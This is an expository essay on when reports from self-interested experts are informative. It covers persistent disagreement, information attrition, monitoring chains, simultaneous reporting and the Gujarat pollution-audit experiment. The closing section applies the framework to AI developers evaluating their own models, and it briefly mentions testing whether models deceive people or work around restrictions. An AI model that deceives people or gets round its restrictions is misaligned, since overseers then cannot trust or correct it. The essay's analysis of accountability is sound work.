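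Neither observer has made a mistake in reasoning. Both give the next report a 50% chance of being a pass, so more reports of the same kind can't reduce their disagreement, and only evidence about the expert could.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this disagreement can persist even when each observer is almost sure how the reports come about. In their example, adapted to the product, one observer starts with a 1/3 probability that the product is good and the other starts with 2/3. The first is 99% sure that the share of passes will settle within half a percentage point of 60% if the product is good, or of 40% if it is bad. The second is equally sure of the same pattern, but with 62% and 38%. Each leaves a 1% chance that the reports have nothing to do with quality, in which case any share of passes is equally likely.

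If the share settles at 60%, the first observer becomes almost certain that the product is good, while the second decides that the reports are uninformative and returns to her initial belief of 2/3. If it settles at 70%, both decide that the reports are uninformative, and their beliefs stay at 1/3 and 2/3 permanently. Before the reports begin, each is therefore about 99% sure that she will learn the truth and that the other won't. Replacing 1% with a much smaller number doesn't remove the disagreement. Moving 60% and 62% closer together doesn't remove it either, provided that each observer's range narrows too.

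A rise from 60% to 70% passes makes the first observer less confident in the product, which may seem odd. Acemoglu and colleagues explain it with the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest a faulty instrument. They also prove that some disagreement can survive even if more passes never lower anyone's belief, although the observers are then no longer nearly certain that they will disagree.

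The form of each observer's doubts matters more. Suppose both start at even odds, the first expects 60% passes from a good product, the second expects 70%, and the share settles at 60%. This is 10 points from what the second observer expected of a good product and 30 points from what she expected of a bad one. If her doubts follow a bell curve, the smaller miss becomes overwhelmingly more probable than the larger one as her doubts shrink, so she comes to agree with the first observer. If the probability of a miss instead falls as the inverse square of its size, the smaller miss stays nine times as probable, and she stops at 90%. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this slower decline is natural when people are unsure how large their errors might be.

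The result has limited practical importance because two observers who are nearly sure of similar rules will agree closely for a long time before they diverge. It takes a couple of thousand reports to tell 60% passes from 62%. Disagreement about the expert's motives appears much earlier, once the record is long enough to show that about half the reports are passes.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine which suspicions are reasonable to start with. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that theories of learning need substantive restrictions on people's beliefs, ideally based on experiments. In the two-draw example, such a restriction might come from data on how often experts with a stake in a product favour it.

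### Whether the source is informative at all

Huang studies an observer who wants to know whether a source of information is useful. As in the work of Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, people choose in turn, each seeing a private signal and all the earlier choices. In Huang's model, the signals are either all informative about which of two actions is right or all noise. An observer who sees only the choices may never find out which, whereas one who saw the signals eventually would, by comparing how often each signal occurred with what each kind of source should produce.

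In Huang's model, whether an outsider can detect a worthless source depends on how often noise produces extreme signals. The people choosing start with no reason to prefer either action, so they lose nothing by treating their signals as informative. If the signals are informative, everyone eventually settles on the right action. If they are noise but extreme values are common, someone always receives a signal strong enough to make them choose differently from the others. The choices then keep switching forever, so the outsider can infer that the source is worthless. If extreme values are rare, people settle on one action even though their signals are noise, and the outsider can't distinguish this from a consensus based on informative signals.

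Suppose signals follow a bell curve centred on +1 or −1 if they are informative and on 0 if they are noise. The outsider then always learns which kind she is watching only if the noise has the larger variance. Huang simulated worthless sources in a setting where informative signals would have had a variance of 2. When the noise had a variance of 3, the outsider's average belief that the source was informative fell to about 0.3 after 60 people, but when the noise had a variance of 1, it levelled off at about 0.48 after 20 people.

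This learning can fail if people start out favouring one action. Once they are sufficiently convinced that the source is noise, they will choose that action whatever their signals, so the outsider can no longer be sure of learning whether the source is informative.

Seeing every signal solves the problem only because Huang assumes that noise never has exactly the same distribution as informative signals. This assumption is reasonable for a source with no motive, but an expert who wants to deceive would copy the informative distribution. If a good product passes 60% of honest tests, he can announce a pass at random 60% of the time without testing anything, and his record will look just like that of a good product however long the observer watches.

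## Fabricated reports when the evidence can run out

An expert who can invent results can produce any record he likes, so an observer who watches only him will never catch him. A second expert could examine the same fact, but that expert can invent results too, so a third must check the second, and so on. Strulovici asks whether the observer can learn anything from a line of such experts when none of them cares about the truth. He finds that it depends on whether the evidence can run out.

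### Two laboratories and two samples

In the doping example, laboratory A is supposed to test sample A and publish a report, and then laboratory B is supposed to test sample B. Suppose the sports authorities try to encourage honest reports by paying each laboratory a bonus if the two reports agree. B has read A's report and can earn the bonus by copying it, so B has no reason to pay for a test. A expects B to copy whatever it writes, so A has no reason to pay for a test either. The two reports always agree, but neither is based on a test of the athlete's samples.

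A cleverer payment rule wouldn't help. B's payment can depend only on the two reports, because nobody else will ever learn what B's sample contained. Once A has reported, the same report therefore pays B best whatever is in the sample. Outside motives, such as a wish for publicity or pressure from a sports body, don't depend on the sample either, so B's report depends at most on what A wrote. A knows this, so it also picks whichever report pays best and leaves its sample untested.

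Adding laboratories makes no difference if they report in turn, whatever the rule for convicting the athlete, such as a majority vote. Nobody can contradict the laboratory that tests the last sample, so its report carries no information. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier laboratory in turn.

### How evidence disappears

*Information attrition* is the shrinking of the evidence left to find. Strulovici gives four causes. Examining evidence can use it up, as a blood test does. Evidence can decay, for instance when a sample is stored badly. People can destroy it on purpose, as in 1973, when CIA director Richard Helms ordered the agency to destroy its documents on MKUltra, a programme of mind-control experiments. Finally, society can stop the search. If researchers announce that a drug harms patients, further trials may become politically impossible, so a false announcement could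 prevent the trials that would have refuted it.

In *Mediated learning*, the abstract of a talk on an earlier version of the paper, Strulovici called his condition "asymptotic scarcity". The older name is helpful because the theory is about whether evidence must eventually become scarce, which a large initial supply doesn't prevent.

### An endless line of experts

The two laboratories know exactly how many samples exist. Detectives and historians usually don't know how much evidence there is, or how much of it their predecessors found, overlooked or made up. Strulovici's general model allows for this. It starts with an unknown number of pieces of evidence, which he calls signals, and an unlimited line of experts. Each expert takes one turn:

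1. He reads all the earlier reports.
2. He decides in private whether to look for a signal, which costs him *c*.
3. If he looks and any signals remain, he finds one with some fixed probability, and nobody can find that signal again.
4. He publishes a report, which costs nothing and can say anything.

The expert's reward can depend in any way on the whole series of reports, including those that come after his. He might earn a bonus for contradicting his predecessors, like a journalist with a scoop, or pay a fine if a successor contradicts him. The reward can't depend on the truth itself, and it is bounded. Strulovici assumes that somebody can design the rewards freely and will pay them exactly as promised. This makes his negative results stronger, since real institutions must use cruder rewards and may not pay them as promised.

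He calls an equilibrium *informative* if at least one expert looks for evidence with a probability above zero. An equilibrium would qualify even if only one expert in a million looked, and did so only one time in a thousand.

### Why nobody looks

Let *F*ᵏ be the probability, before anyone starts looking, that at least *k* signals exist. Strulovici's Theorem 1 gives each *k* a positive threshold, which depends on the cost of looking, the range of possible rewards and the chance of finding a signal. If *F*ᵏ is below its threshold for even one *k*, no equilibrium is informative, whatever rewards are chosen within that range.

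The threshold for *k* = 1 is easy to derive. Let *R* be the gap between an expert's best and worst possible rewards, and let *F* be the chance that any evidence remains when his turn comes. If none remains, he will look, find nothing and then write some report. He could have written the same report without looking, and his successors, who have nothing to find either, would have responded in the same way. Looking therefore gains him nothing in this case. If some evidence does remain, looking can improve his reward by at most *R*. He will look only if

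$$F \times R \ge c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad F \ge \frac{c}{R}$$

If the gap between the best and worst rewards is 50 times the cost of looking, nobody looks once the chance that evidence remains is below 2%.

For larger values of *k*, simple backward reasoning isn't enough, because nobody knows who will find the last signal. A discovery might mean that there is one signal fewer to find, or it might be the tip of an iceberg. If it contradicts earlier reports, it might suggest that earlier experts invented their findings, in which case more real evidence is left than people thought. Strulovici deals with this by induction. Suppose he has already shown that nobody will look unless the chance that at least *k* signals remain is above some floor. He then needs a floor for *k* + 1, and he gets it by assuming that there isn't one and deriving a contradiction:

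1. If there is no floor, some expert is willing to look even though the chance that *k* + 1 signals remain is as close to zero as we like. Almost certainly, then, at most *k* remain. Later reports are unlikely to change this, because a rational observer gives a probability at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever growing a hundredfold.
2. With at most *k* signals left, any real discovery leaves fewer than *k*. Discoveries therefore push down the chance that at least *k* remain.
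3. That chance can't go below the floor for *k* while anyone is still looking. Consider an expert who is willing to look when it is already almost as low as it can be. There is hardly any room for further discoveries, so his successors will probably never look.
4. If his successors don't look, their reports will respond to what he writes and not to the evidence. Looking is then worth almost nothing to him, and certainly less than *c*, so he won't look after all.

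The proof shows that all the thresholds are above zero, but it gives a usable number only for *k* = 1. A regulator therefore can't use it to determine how much scarcity is too much when the supply of evidence has no definite maximum.

### Why a thousand samples are no better than two

If the supply of signals has a maximum, the theorem implies that nobody ever looks, however large the rewards are, provided they are finite. Suppose everyone knows that there are exactly 1,000 signals. The chance that at least 1,001 exist is zero, which is below any threshold. An expert will use the first signal only if someone may check him with another, and the expert who checks him needs a checker too. This chain would eventually reach the last two signals, where the experts would be in the same position as the two laboratories. Everyone can foresee that honesty would fail at that point, so it fails at the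 start.

The experts give up because the evidence would run out if they used it. Strulovici points out that this is paradoxical, since their giving up leaves all 1,000 signals unused. He calls this *virtual attrition*.

An uncertain supply of signals can be better for honest reporting than a large one. Suppose there is at least one signal, and each time someone finds one there is a 50% chance that another exists. The average number of signals is then only two, but no expert can ever be sure that he has found the last one. Another of Strulovici's theorems shows that large enough rewards can produce honest reports with this kind of supply.

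Strulovici applies the paradox to psychology experiments that work only once on each person, because past participants know what to expect. Each repetition therefore leaves fewer people on whom the result can be checked. His example is Philip Zimbardo's 1971 Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. Zimbardo later admitted that he had told the guards how to treat the prisoners, which greatly reduces the experiment's scientific value.

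Psychologists may still run honest experiments despite this argument. With 1,000 signals, it requires every expert to expect a successor hundreds of places later to be dishonest, and to be sure that everyone in between expects this too. A little doubt about this can be enough to restore honest reports, as in the case of the laboratories below.

### Witnesses who learn for free

The argument about the laboratories relies on tests being costly. If testing were free and B gained nothing from either result, B would lose nothing by telling the truth. Honest reporting by B would be an equilibrium, and the authorities could pay A to match B's report. Some people learn facts for free, such as a passer-by who happens to see a crime.

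Strulovici therefore adds witnesses to the line. A witness receives a signal at no cost, but he also has private feelings about what to say, such as dislike of the accused or a wish to protect a friend. These feelings vary smoothly across witnesses, so hardly anyone is exactly indifferent between two statements. Strulovici also assumes that each signal found makes it more likely that none are left, and that the content of a witness's signal never suggests a larger supply. Under these conditions, his Theorem 3, like Theorem 1, establishes thresholds above zero. If the supply falls below one of them, neither investigators nor witnesses report anything informative.

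The witness's feelings take the place of the cost. Suppose he can say either "guilty" or "innocent". What he saw can affect his choice only if it changes the reward he expects, which requires a later witness to say something informative. If that is unlikely, what he saw will sway him only if his feelings are almost evenly balanced between the two answers, which is rare. The same is true of later witnesses, so informative testimony is even less likely than he first thought. When evidence is scarce enough, the only consistent outcome is that nobody's testimony depends on what they saw.

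Suppose the only experts left are witnesses, each has two possible statements, and the strength of their feelings about each statement is spread evenly over a range as wide as the range of rewards. The bound in the proof then rules out informative testimony once the chance of any further evidence is below about 10%. If the feelings are only a tenth as strong, the threshold is about 1.2%. Witnesses who care less about what they say are therefore easier to keep honest, but even weak feelings prevent informative testimony when further evidence is very unlikely.

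### Experts who might care about the truth

Strulovici treats his theorems as a reference point, not as a claim that people never learn through experts in practice. He infers that where such learning succeeds, at least one of the theorems' premises must fail.

The premise that experts are indifferent to the truth may be the easiest to violate. Suppose laboratory A thinks that B will probably copy its report, but that there is a small chance B is honest and will test its sample whatever the payments are. Tests are perfectly accurate, half of the athletes tested have doped, and A gets a bonus of 50 times the cost of a test if the reports agree. If A invents its report, an honest B will contradict it half the time. A therefore does better to test if the chance that B is honest exceeds 4%. The public then learns the truth from A, even if B only copies A's report.

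If only 5% of the athletes have doped, A can write "negative" without testing, and an honest B will agree 95% of the time. The chance that B is honest must now exceed 40% for the same bonus to work, so a bonus for agreement alone is a poor way to uncover something rare.

Beliefs about B's honesty matter as much as whether B is honest. If everyone thinks an honest B is corrupt, the public will ignore its report, and A will see no risk in contradicting it. A still has reason to test when B is corrupt but everyone thinks it is honest. Strulovici concludes that trust in institutions can be self-fulfilling, and that scandals do damage beyond the cases they expose because they weaken the belief that keeps other experts honest.

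### Larger rewards, and checks on the checkers

Larger rewards make experts willing to look for scarcer evidence. If the range of rewards is 5,000 times the cost of looking, the threshold for *k* = 1 falls from 2% to 0.02%. But when the supply has a known maximum, no finite reward is enough.

One could also investigate the laboratory instead of the sample, by checking whether B's staff really ran the test. Each investigation creates a new fact for someone else to check, so this kind of evidence need not run out. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, studies a chain of such investigations, in which each monitor looks into the accusation that the previous one made. The difficulty is that a monitor who discovers that his predecessor made an accusation without proof can offer to keep quiet in exchange for a bribe.

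To deter bribery, the reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as the punishment that person would suffer. To deter false accusations, the punishment for making one must be larger than the reward for accusing, because false accusers don't always get caught. Each monitor's reward must therefore be larger than the last. Suppose an investigation uncovers wrongdoing half the time and no reward can exceed 50 times the cost of investigating. By Strulovici's formula, each reward must then be at least 1% larger than the one before, so even if the first reward is as small as possible, rewards pass the limit after about 390 rounds. Because honest investigation can't continue forever, it breaks down from the start.

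The theory began with this bribery problem. *Can rules and institutions be sustained by self-interested agents?* (Strulovici, 2016), an early outline, relied heavily on it to argue that a purely self-interested society would collapse. The 2020 paper, which Strulovici still lists as a working paper, assumes that nobody takes bribes and finds that learning can fail anyway.

### Reports made at the same time

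B can copy A only because it reports second. If both laboratories had to report at the same time, a bonus for agreement could work, because a laboratory that expected the other to test honestly would want to test too.

In *Robust Implementation with Costly Information*, Pei and Strulovici (2024) examine this idea with a chief executive who asks two experts to report simultaneously on whether a contract is legally sound. They confirm that a bonus for matching reports can make both experts read the contract, even if the executive never finds out whether they were right. But the reports would also match if both experts wrote "sound" without reading anything. Pei and Strulovici prove that if experts don't care about the truth, every payment scheme with a finite list of possible reports has an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything.

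The honest equilibrium can also be fragile. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the first expert will profit if the executive signs, and would therefore write "sound" regardless. Each expert has only partial information about this. If the second expert thinks his colleague is more likely than not to be biased, he will write "sound" too, to match. An unbiased first expert who thinks the second is probably in that position will do the same. The same reasoning applies at every further level of suspicion, so in the only equilibrium neither expert reads the contract, however small the original chance of bias. Pei and Strulovici design a more elaborate scheme that withstands such rare biases.

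Strulovici also raises practical objections. Someone has to collect the simultaneous reports, and a collector who wants a particular answer can secretly help the experts agree on it. Scarce evidence also makes it harder to compare reports. If there is only one murder weapon, two honest detectives can't both find it, so a difference between their reports doesn't show that either is lying.

### Truth that comes out later

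The theorems assume that the truth never becomes public by any other route. If it sometimes does, payments can depend on it. *Elicitability* (2025) gives the example of a firm that could falsify its own clinical trials without detection. The firm reports its estimate μ of the chance that a trial will succeed, and the payer later sees the result *x*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the payment is

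$$1 - (\mu - x)^2$$

the firm earns most on average by reporting what it really believes.

The same formula could keep a single laboratory honest even with nobody to check it. Suppose the maximum payment is 50 times the cost of a test, the test is perfectly accurate, and half of the athletes have doped. Without testing, the laboratory does best to report a 50% chance that an athlete has doped, which earns it three quarters of the maximum if the truth comes out. With a test, it earns the full amount if the truth comes out. The difference is 12.5 times the cost of the test, so testing is worthwhile if the chance that the truth will come out is above 8%.

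But the payer must be able to see the truth for itself. Strulovici notes in the abstract for the *Mediated learning* talk that even an accidental discovery reaches the public through someone whose motives people may question. An athlete's confession ten years later is one more report, and he may be confessing to sell a book. By contrast, anyone can go and look at a collapsed bridge.

Strulovici doubts that repeated crimes would reveal the truth about earlier ones and so give investigators a reason to get the first case right. A guilty person whom they wrongly clear may offend again, but the new crime could reveal his guilt in the first only if past crimes that he alone knows about affect his decision to commit another. If his motives are purely selfish, they can affect it only when he is exactly indifferent between offending and not, and any small private gain or loss from the crime would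 end that indifference.

### The Reichstag fire

Historians often face several of these problems at once. Strulovici's example is the fire that destroyed the German parliament building on 27 February 1933. The Nazis blamed communists and used the fire to justify emergency powers, which helped them consolidate their rule. A court convicted a young Dutchman, Marinus van der Lubbe.

According to Strulovici, historians long ago rejected the claim of a communist plot, but most also accepted that the Nazis had not started the fire. They relied on Fritz Tobias, who argued in articles published in 1959 and 1960 that van der Lubbe had acted alone. In 2001 Alexander Bahar and Wilfried Kugel, two historians who had studied the Gestapo's archives, concluded that members of the SA, the Nazi paramilitary force, were responsible. Benjamin Hett argued in 2014 that one man could not have set the fire. In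 2019 a German news organization published a sworn statement from 1955 by Hans-Martin Lennings, a former SA man. He said that he and others had driven van der Lubbe to the building and found it already burning.

By then most of the other evidence was gone. The authorities had beheaded van der Lubbe in 1934, and Hitler's purge that summer, the Night of the Long Knives, had killed all but one of the SA men allegedly involved. The physical traces of the fire had disappeared. Tobias had known about Lennings's statement, which contradicted his theory, and had kept it hidden until he died.

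Strulovici thinks that the strongest case against the Nazis now depends on Lennings's word. Lennings was a witness who had learned what he knew without effort, and it isn't clear what he stood to gain, unless he simply wanted to set the record straight. A reader who believes this was his motive should take the statement seriously, but one who suspects some unknown grudge can't check this by questioning him or anyone who was with him.

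If all the theory's premises had held, nobody would have searched the archives, but several historians did. They may have cared about the answer, and they may also have expected colleagues to check their work, which is possible with archives because reading a document doesn't use it up. The theory better describes the testimony, which disappeared as the witnesses died and which a historian with a stake in the matter suppressed for decades.

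### When it is rational to ignore every report

Strulovici calls an observer *cynical* if she believes that no expert cares about the truth and that all the experts know this about one another. If the evidence is also subject to attrition, every report has a likelihood ratio of 1 for her, and she should ignore it.

Two cynics hear that an athlete has failed a doping test. One starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that he doped, perhaps because she supports his team, and the other starts at 80%. Both laboratories report a positive, but the cynics don't change their estimates, and a hundred more reports wouldn't change them either. The observers in Acemoglu and colleagues' work disagreed because they drew different conclusions from the same record, whereas the cynics keep their initial opinions because they both consider the record worthless. Strulovici suggests that this is why reasonable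 people can stay divided over whether a politician took bribes, when each side begins with its own party's view and the documents may no longer exist.

The position depends on the observers having almost no trust in the laboratories. Suppose each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of being honest, and a dishonest one reports a positive half the time whatever the athlete did. Two positives then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, and the two observers' probabilities that he doped become 27% and 86%. If the chance of honesty is 50%, the ratio is 9 and the probabilities become 69% and 97%. The observers still disagree, but both now think he probably doped.

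Complete cynics will struggle to discover that they are wrong, because an honest report looks exactly like an invented one and nobody can show them the difference once the samples are gone. If the laboratories know that the public has stopped listening, they also lose one of their reasons to run the tests.

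## What makes experts' reports informative again

When evidence is reproducible, another expert can always check the previous one's report, so an observer can make each expert's pay depend on what later experts find. For example, any number of people can check a mathematical proof, and physicists can measure the mass of an electron as often as they wish. But when the evidence is a limited supply of samples, the laboratory that holds the last one can report whatever it likes, because nobody can contradict it.

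### Paying for reports that later tests confirm

Strulovici proves in his Theorem 2 that such payments can work when each discovery leaves the same chance, ρ, that more evidence remains. For every ρ above zero, he constructs rewards and an equilibrium in which experts look for evidence. In his Proposition 1, he proves a stronger result for reproducible evidence, where ρ = 1. The observer picks two beliefs, one below her starting belief and one above it, such as 1% and 99%. If the rewards and punishments are large enough, there is an equilibrium in which every expert tests and reports his result truthfully until her belief has passed one of the two.

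A simplified payment, which is not in Strulovici's paper, shows the mechanism. Suppose later reports will settle whether a product is good, and the observer currently believes that it is with probability *p*. An expert who reports "good" gains *R*(1 − *p*) if the later reports vindicate him and loses *Rp* if they don't. An expert who reports "bad" gains *Rp* if he is right and loses *R*(1 − *p*) if he is wrong. Someone who guesses "good" without testing expects

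$$p \times R(1-p) - (1-p) \times Rp = 0$$

and guessing "bad" also earns nothing on average. If he runs a test with accuracy π and reports the result, he expects

$$2p(1-p)(2\pi-1)R$$

minus the cost of the test, *c*.

The expert gains from testing because the result changes his own belief before he reports. If his belief moves from *p* to *q*, reporting "good" earns him *R*(*q* − *p*) on average and reporting "bad" earns him *R*(*p* − *q*). When the observer is 95% sure that the product is good, a failure on the standard test lowers the expert's belief only to 92.7%. He still thinks the product is probably good, but because his belief fell, he earns more by reporting "bad", so the observer learns of the failure.

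The standard test has an accuracy of 0.6, so for experts to keep testing, *R* must exceed 10*c* when the observer's belief is 50%, about 53*c* when it is 95%, and about 253*c* when it is 99%. No finite reward will keep experts testing until the observer is certain. If *R* is 50*c*, they stop when passes outnumber failures by eight, or failures outnumber passes by eight. This takes 37 tests on average and leaves the observer's belief at 96% or 4%.

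This payment assumes that later reports settle the fact. Strulovici's own scheme pays each expert according to the observer's belief when testing stops, which seems to put the expert who could stop it in the position of the last laboratory. Suppose testing stops when the observer's belief reaches 96% or 4%, and it is now 94.5%. One more pass would end testing and nobody would check it, so the scheme pays nothing for that pass. The expert can earn money only by reporting a failure, which sends the question back to other experts.

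If the expert invents a failure, the search has a 3.3% chance of eventually ending at 4% and vindicating him. The chance is 4.7% if he has really seen one, because the product is then somewhat more likely to be bad. If the reward for vindication is about 30 times the penalty, reporting an invented failure earns nothing on average, while reporting a real one is profitable. By this calculation, the reward must be about 167 times the cost of a test.

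When the evidence may run out, the rewards have to be larger, because many searches will end inconclusively. If ρ is 0.99, about 72% of searches that start at even odds will reach a probability of 96% or 4%. If ρ is 0.5, only about one in 4,300 will, and the rewards must rise by a factor of roughly 4,300. The theorem covers both cases, but few institutions could afford the rewards in the second.

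The honest equilibrium also depends on what experts expect of each other. If an expert thinks his successors will invent their reports, a test won't help him predict what they will write, so he won't pay for one. Later reports can also confirm a mistake, as retests of the contaminated swabs would have done in the Phantom of Heilbronn case.

### A few experts who tell the truth

An honest expert late in the line can give earlier experts a reason to report truthfully, even if nobody comes after him. Strulovici notes that if everyone knows a particular later expert will find and report the truth, the pay of everyone before him can depend on that expert's report. A small chance *h* that he is honest is enough, provided the rewards are on the order of 1/*h*.

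Suppose that, under the simplified payment, the observer is at even odds, an earlier expert can run the standard test, and the last expert will discover the truth if he is honest, which has probability *h*. The earlier expert then gains 0.1*hR* from testing. This must exceed the test's cost *c*, so *R* must exceed 10*c*/*h*, which is 200*c* if the chance of honesty is 5% and 1,000*c* if it is 1%. The result is the same whether a dishonest last expert copies the earlier report or writes one at random. But if everyone expects him to write "good" regardless, the earlier expert will want to write "good" too, so the payer must reduce the reward for that answer.

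Lost trust can therefore be self-fulfilling. Suppose the reward is 500*c*, so that experts test as long as they think the chance of an honest successor is above 2%. If a scandal lowers their estimate from 3% to 1%, they all stop testing, even though no honest expert has left the profession. The public is then right to distrust them.

An honest expert also needs a sample to examine. If none is left when his turn comes, his honesty does not help anyone check the earlier reports.

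Strulovici offers some untested conjectures about how to get more experts who care about the truth. He expects professional oaths to be more common where evidence runs out, which might explain why courts use them and physics laboratories don't. Juries bring in people whose interests are closer to the public's, but only for questions that need little expertise. Experts can also have a financial reason to find the truth, as investors in a new product do.

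### Two reports at the same time

If two experts report simultaneously, neither can copy the other, and a bonus for matching reports can lead both to investigate. But a slight suspicion of bias can spread until both give the same answer without investigating. Pei and Strulovici prevent this by treating the possible answers differently from one another.

In their example, two investigators report whether a defendant is guilty. The court convicts only if both say "guilty". It pays them nothing if they disagree, a bonus if both say "innocent", and a larger bonus if both say "guilty".

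Suppose the larger bonus is twice the smaller one and the cost of investigating is tiny compared with either. An unbiased investigator who has found proof of guilt will say "innocent" only if he thinks the chance that his colleague will say it too is above two-thirds. With equal bonuses, the threshold would be one half. Suspicion can still spread from cases in which one investigator is biased to cases in which his colleague only fears that he is, then to cases in which he fears his colleague's fear. But each group of cases must now be less than half as common as the one before, so if one investigator in 1,000 is biased towards acquittal, false reports can affect at most about 2 cases in 1,000.

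An investigator who badly wants a conviction can't get one alone. If the defendant is innocent and his colleague says so, the investigator loses his bonus by saying "guilty", without changing the verdict. But if investigating is very expensive for him, he may still say "guilty" without looking and hope that his colleague has found proof.

Pei and Strulovici offer this investigator a third report, which counts as "guilty" for the verdict but earns a bonus if his colleague says "innocent". When most defendants are innocent, he prefers this report to a plain "guilty". His colleague then has no reason to answer "guilty" without proof, because that answer would match only a plain "guilty". The method works unless guilt and innocence are exactly equally likely, and a modified version tolerates small errors in what the investigators see and write.

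The scheme protects only against rare biases. Pei and Strulovici prove that no scheme with a finite list of reports can work for every combination of biases. Their scheme also cannot remove the equilibrium in which neither investigator looks, so the court still depends on each investigator expecting the other to look.

### Watching the experts

An observer can also have someone investigate the expert instead of the fact. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 2007 that three monitors could watch each other in a circle. Strulovici objects that each would then have some control over his own monitor, which invites collusion. Giving every monitor a new monitor removes that control, but a monitor can still collude with the person he monitors. If a monitor would earn 10 for exposing a false accusation and the accuser would be fined 15, a bribe of 12 leaves both better off.

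To prevent such deals, rewards must grow along the chain until no budget can cover them, and better detection only slows the growth. If the largest possible reward is 50 times the cost of investigating, rewards reach the limit after about 20,000 rounds when investigations uncover 99% of wrongdoing, and after about 390 when they uncover half. In both cases, the chain fails from the start. Strulovici's proof doesn't apply if investigations never miss anything. He also mentions that using several monitors at each step might make bribery harder, although the monitors would have to agree on their findings.

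Threats are another danger, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) study in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*.

Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes a contract that gives a monitor reason to do his job even if his observations are private and costly. As Strulovici describes it, the person in charge secretly asks people to break the rules and checks whether the monitor reports them. She needs no second monitor because she already knows about the violations she ordered.

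Suppose an airport manager hides a forbidden object in one in 50 bags. Searching a bag costs the screener *c*, and he pays a fine if he misses a planted object. A fine above 50*c* makes it worthwhile for him to search every bag. The manager must also penalize false alarms, or the screener could flag every bag without looking.

Strulovici thinks planted violations suit repeated tasks in which someone can fake a violation with little harm to society. They can't help with a single past event, such as the Reichstag fire. The manager also has to keep her promises about pay and not collude with the people under inspection. If the screener can recognize planted objects, he may find all of them and miss the real ones.

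### Auditors paid by the plants they inspect

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have outside environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who is supposed to measure its pollution three times a year and report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to test whether changing the auditors' incentives would make them more truthful (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

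The low price of the existing audits was a good reason to doubt them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors could hardly have been taking all the required measurements for what they were paid.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a reformed system:

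- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

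Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat measurements.

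The pattern points to fabrication. An auditor who took several readings and reported the lowest would often have had a very low one to report, but very low readings were less common in the audits than in the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues suggest that even when a plant's air was clean, writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than documenting the clean air.

The reform greatly reduced false reports. Across all pollutants, the results were:

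| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, turns these figures into likelihood ratios. It assumes that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as a violation. If so, auditors under the old system passed about 65% of readings that were over the limit, so a report of compliance had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, the same as one pass on the standard test. Under the reformed system they passed about 14%, which gives a ratio of about 7. Someone who started at even odds that a reading was within the limit should have moved to 61% after a report of compliance under the old system and to 88% after one under the reformed system.

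Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the reformed system. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme. Comparing these auditors' reports with the repeat measurements gives a less certain result because the sample is much smaller.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because all the treated plants got the whole package. Reported pollution at those plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all, while the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the least accurate. An auditor who cared only about that year's money would therefore still have invented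 his readings. Fear of losing future work or certification may have made up the difference, and honesty may have helped too.

The repeat measurements served the same purpose as Rahman's planted violations. Pollution varies from plant to plant and from week to week, so an auditor who didn't measure it was likely to be caught. Nobody checked the engineering colleges that made the repeat measurements. In Strulovici's terms, they were the last experts in the line. The reform worked because they measured honestly anyway, perhaps because the researchers who hired them wanted accurate data. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

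Plants responded to the more truthful reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 when the highest 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit didn't rise significantly. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times.

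Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, although the cost figure excludes some of what plants spent to reduce pollution.

The reform did less about selection. Plants still knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. In each year of the experiment, about 30% of the treated plants filed no audit report, roughly the same share as before. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were among those that filed no report. A regulator who read only the reports would have missed these plants, even if the reports were truthful.

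## AI audits that rest on the developer's own evaluations

The companies that build the most capable AI models measure the risks of their own products, much as the Gujarat plants paid for measurements of their own smoke. Before releasing a model, a developer typically tests whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives people or works around restrictions. The developer then publishes some of the results and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The public and regulators are the observers, and the developer is an expert with a stake in what they believe.

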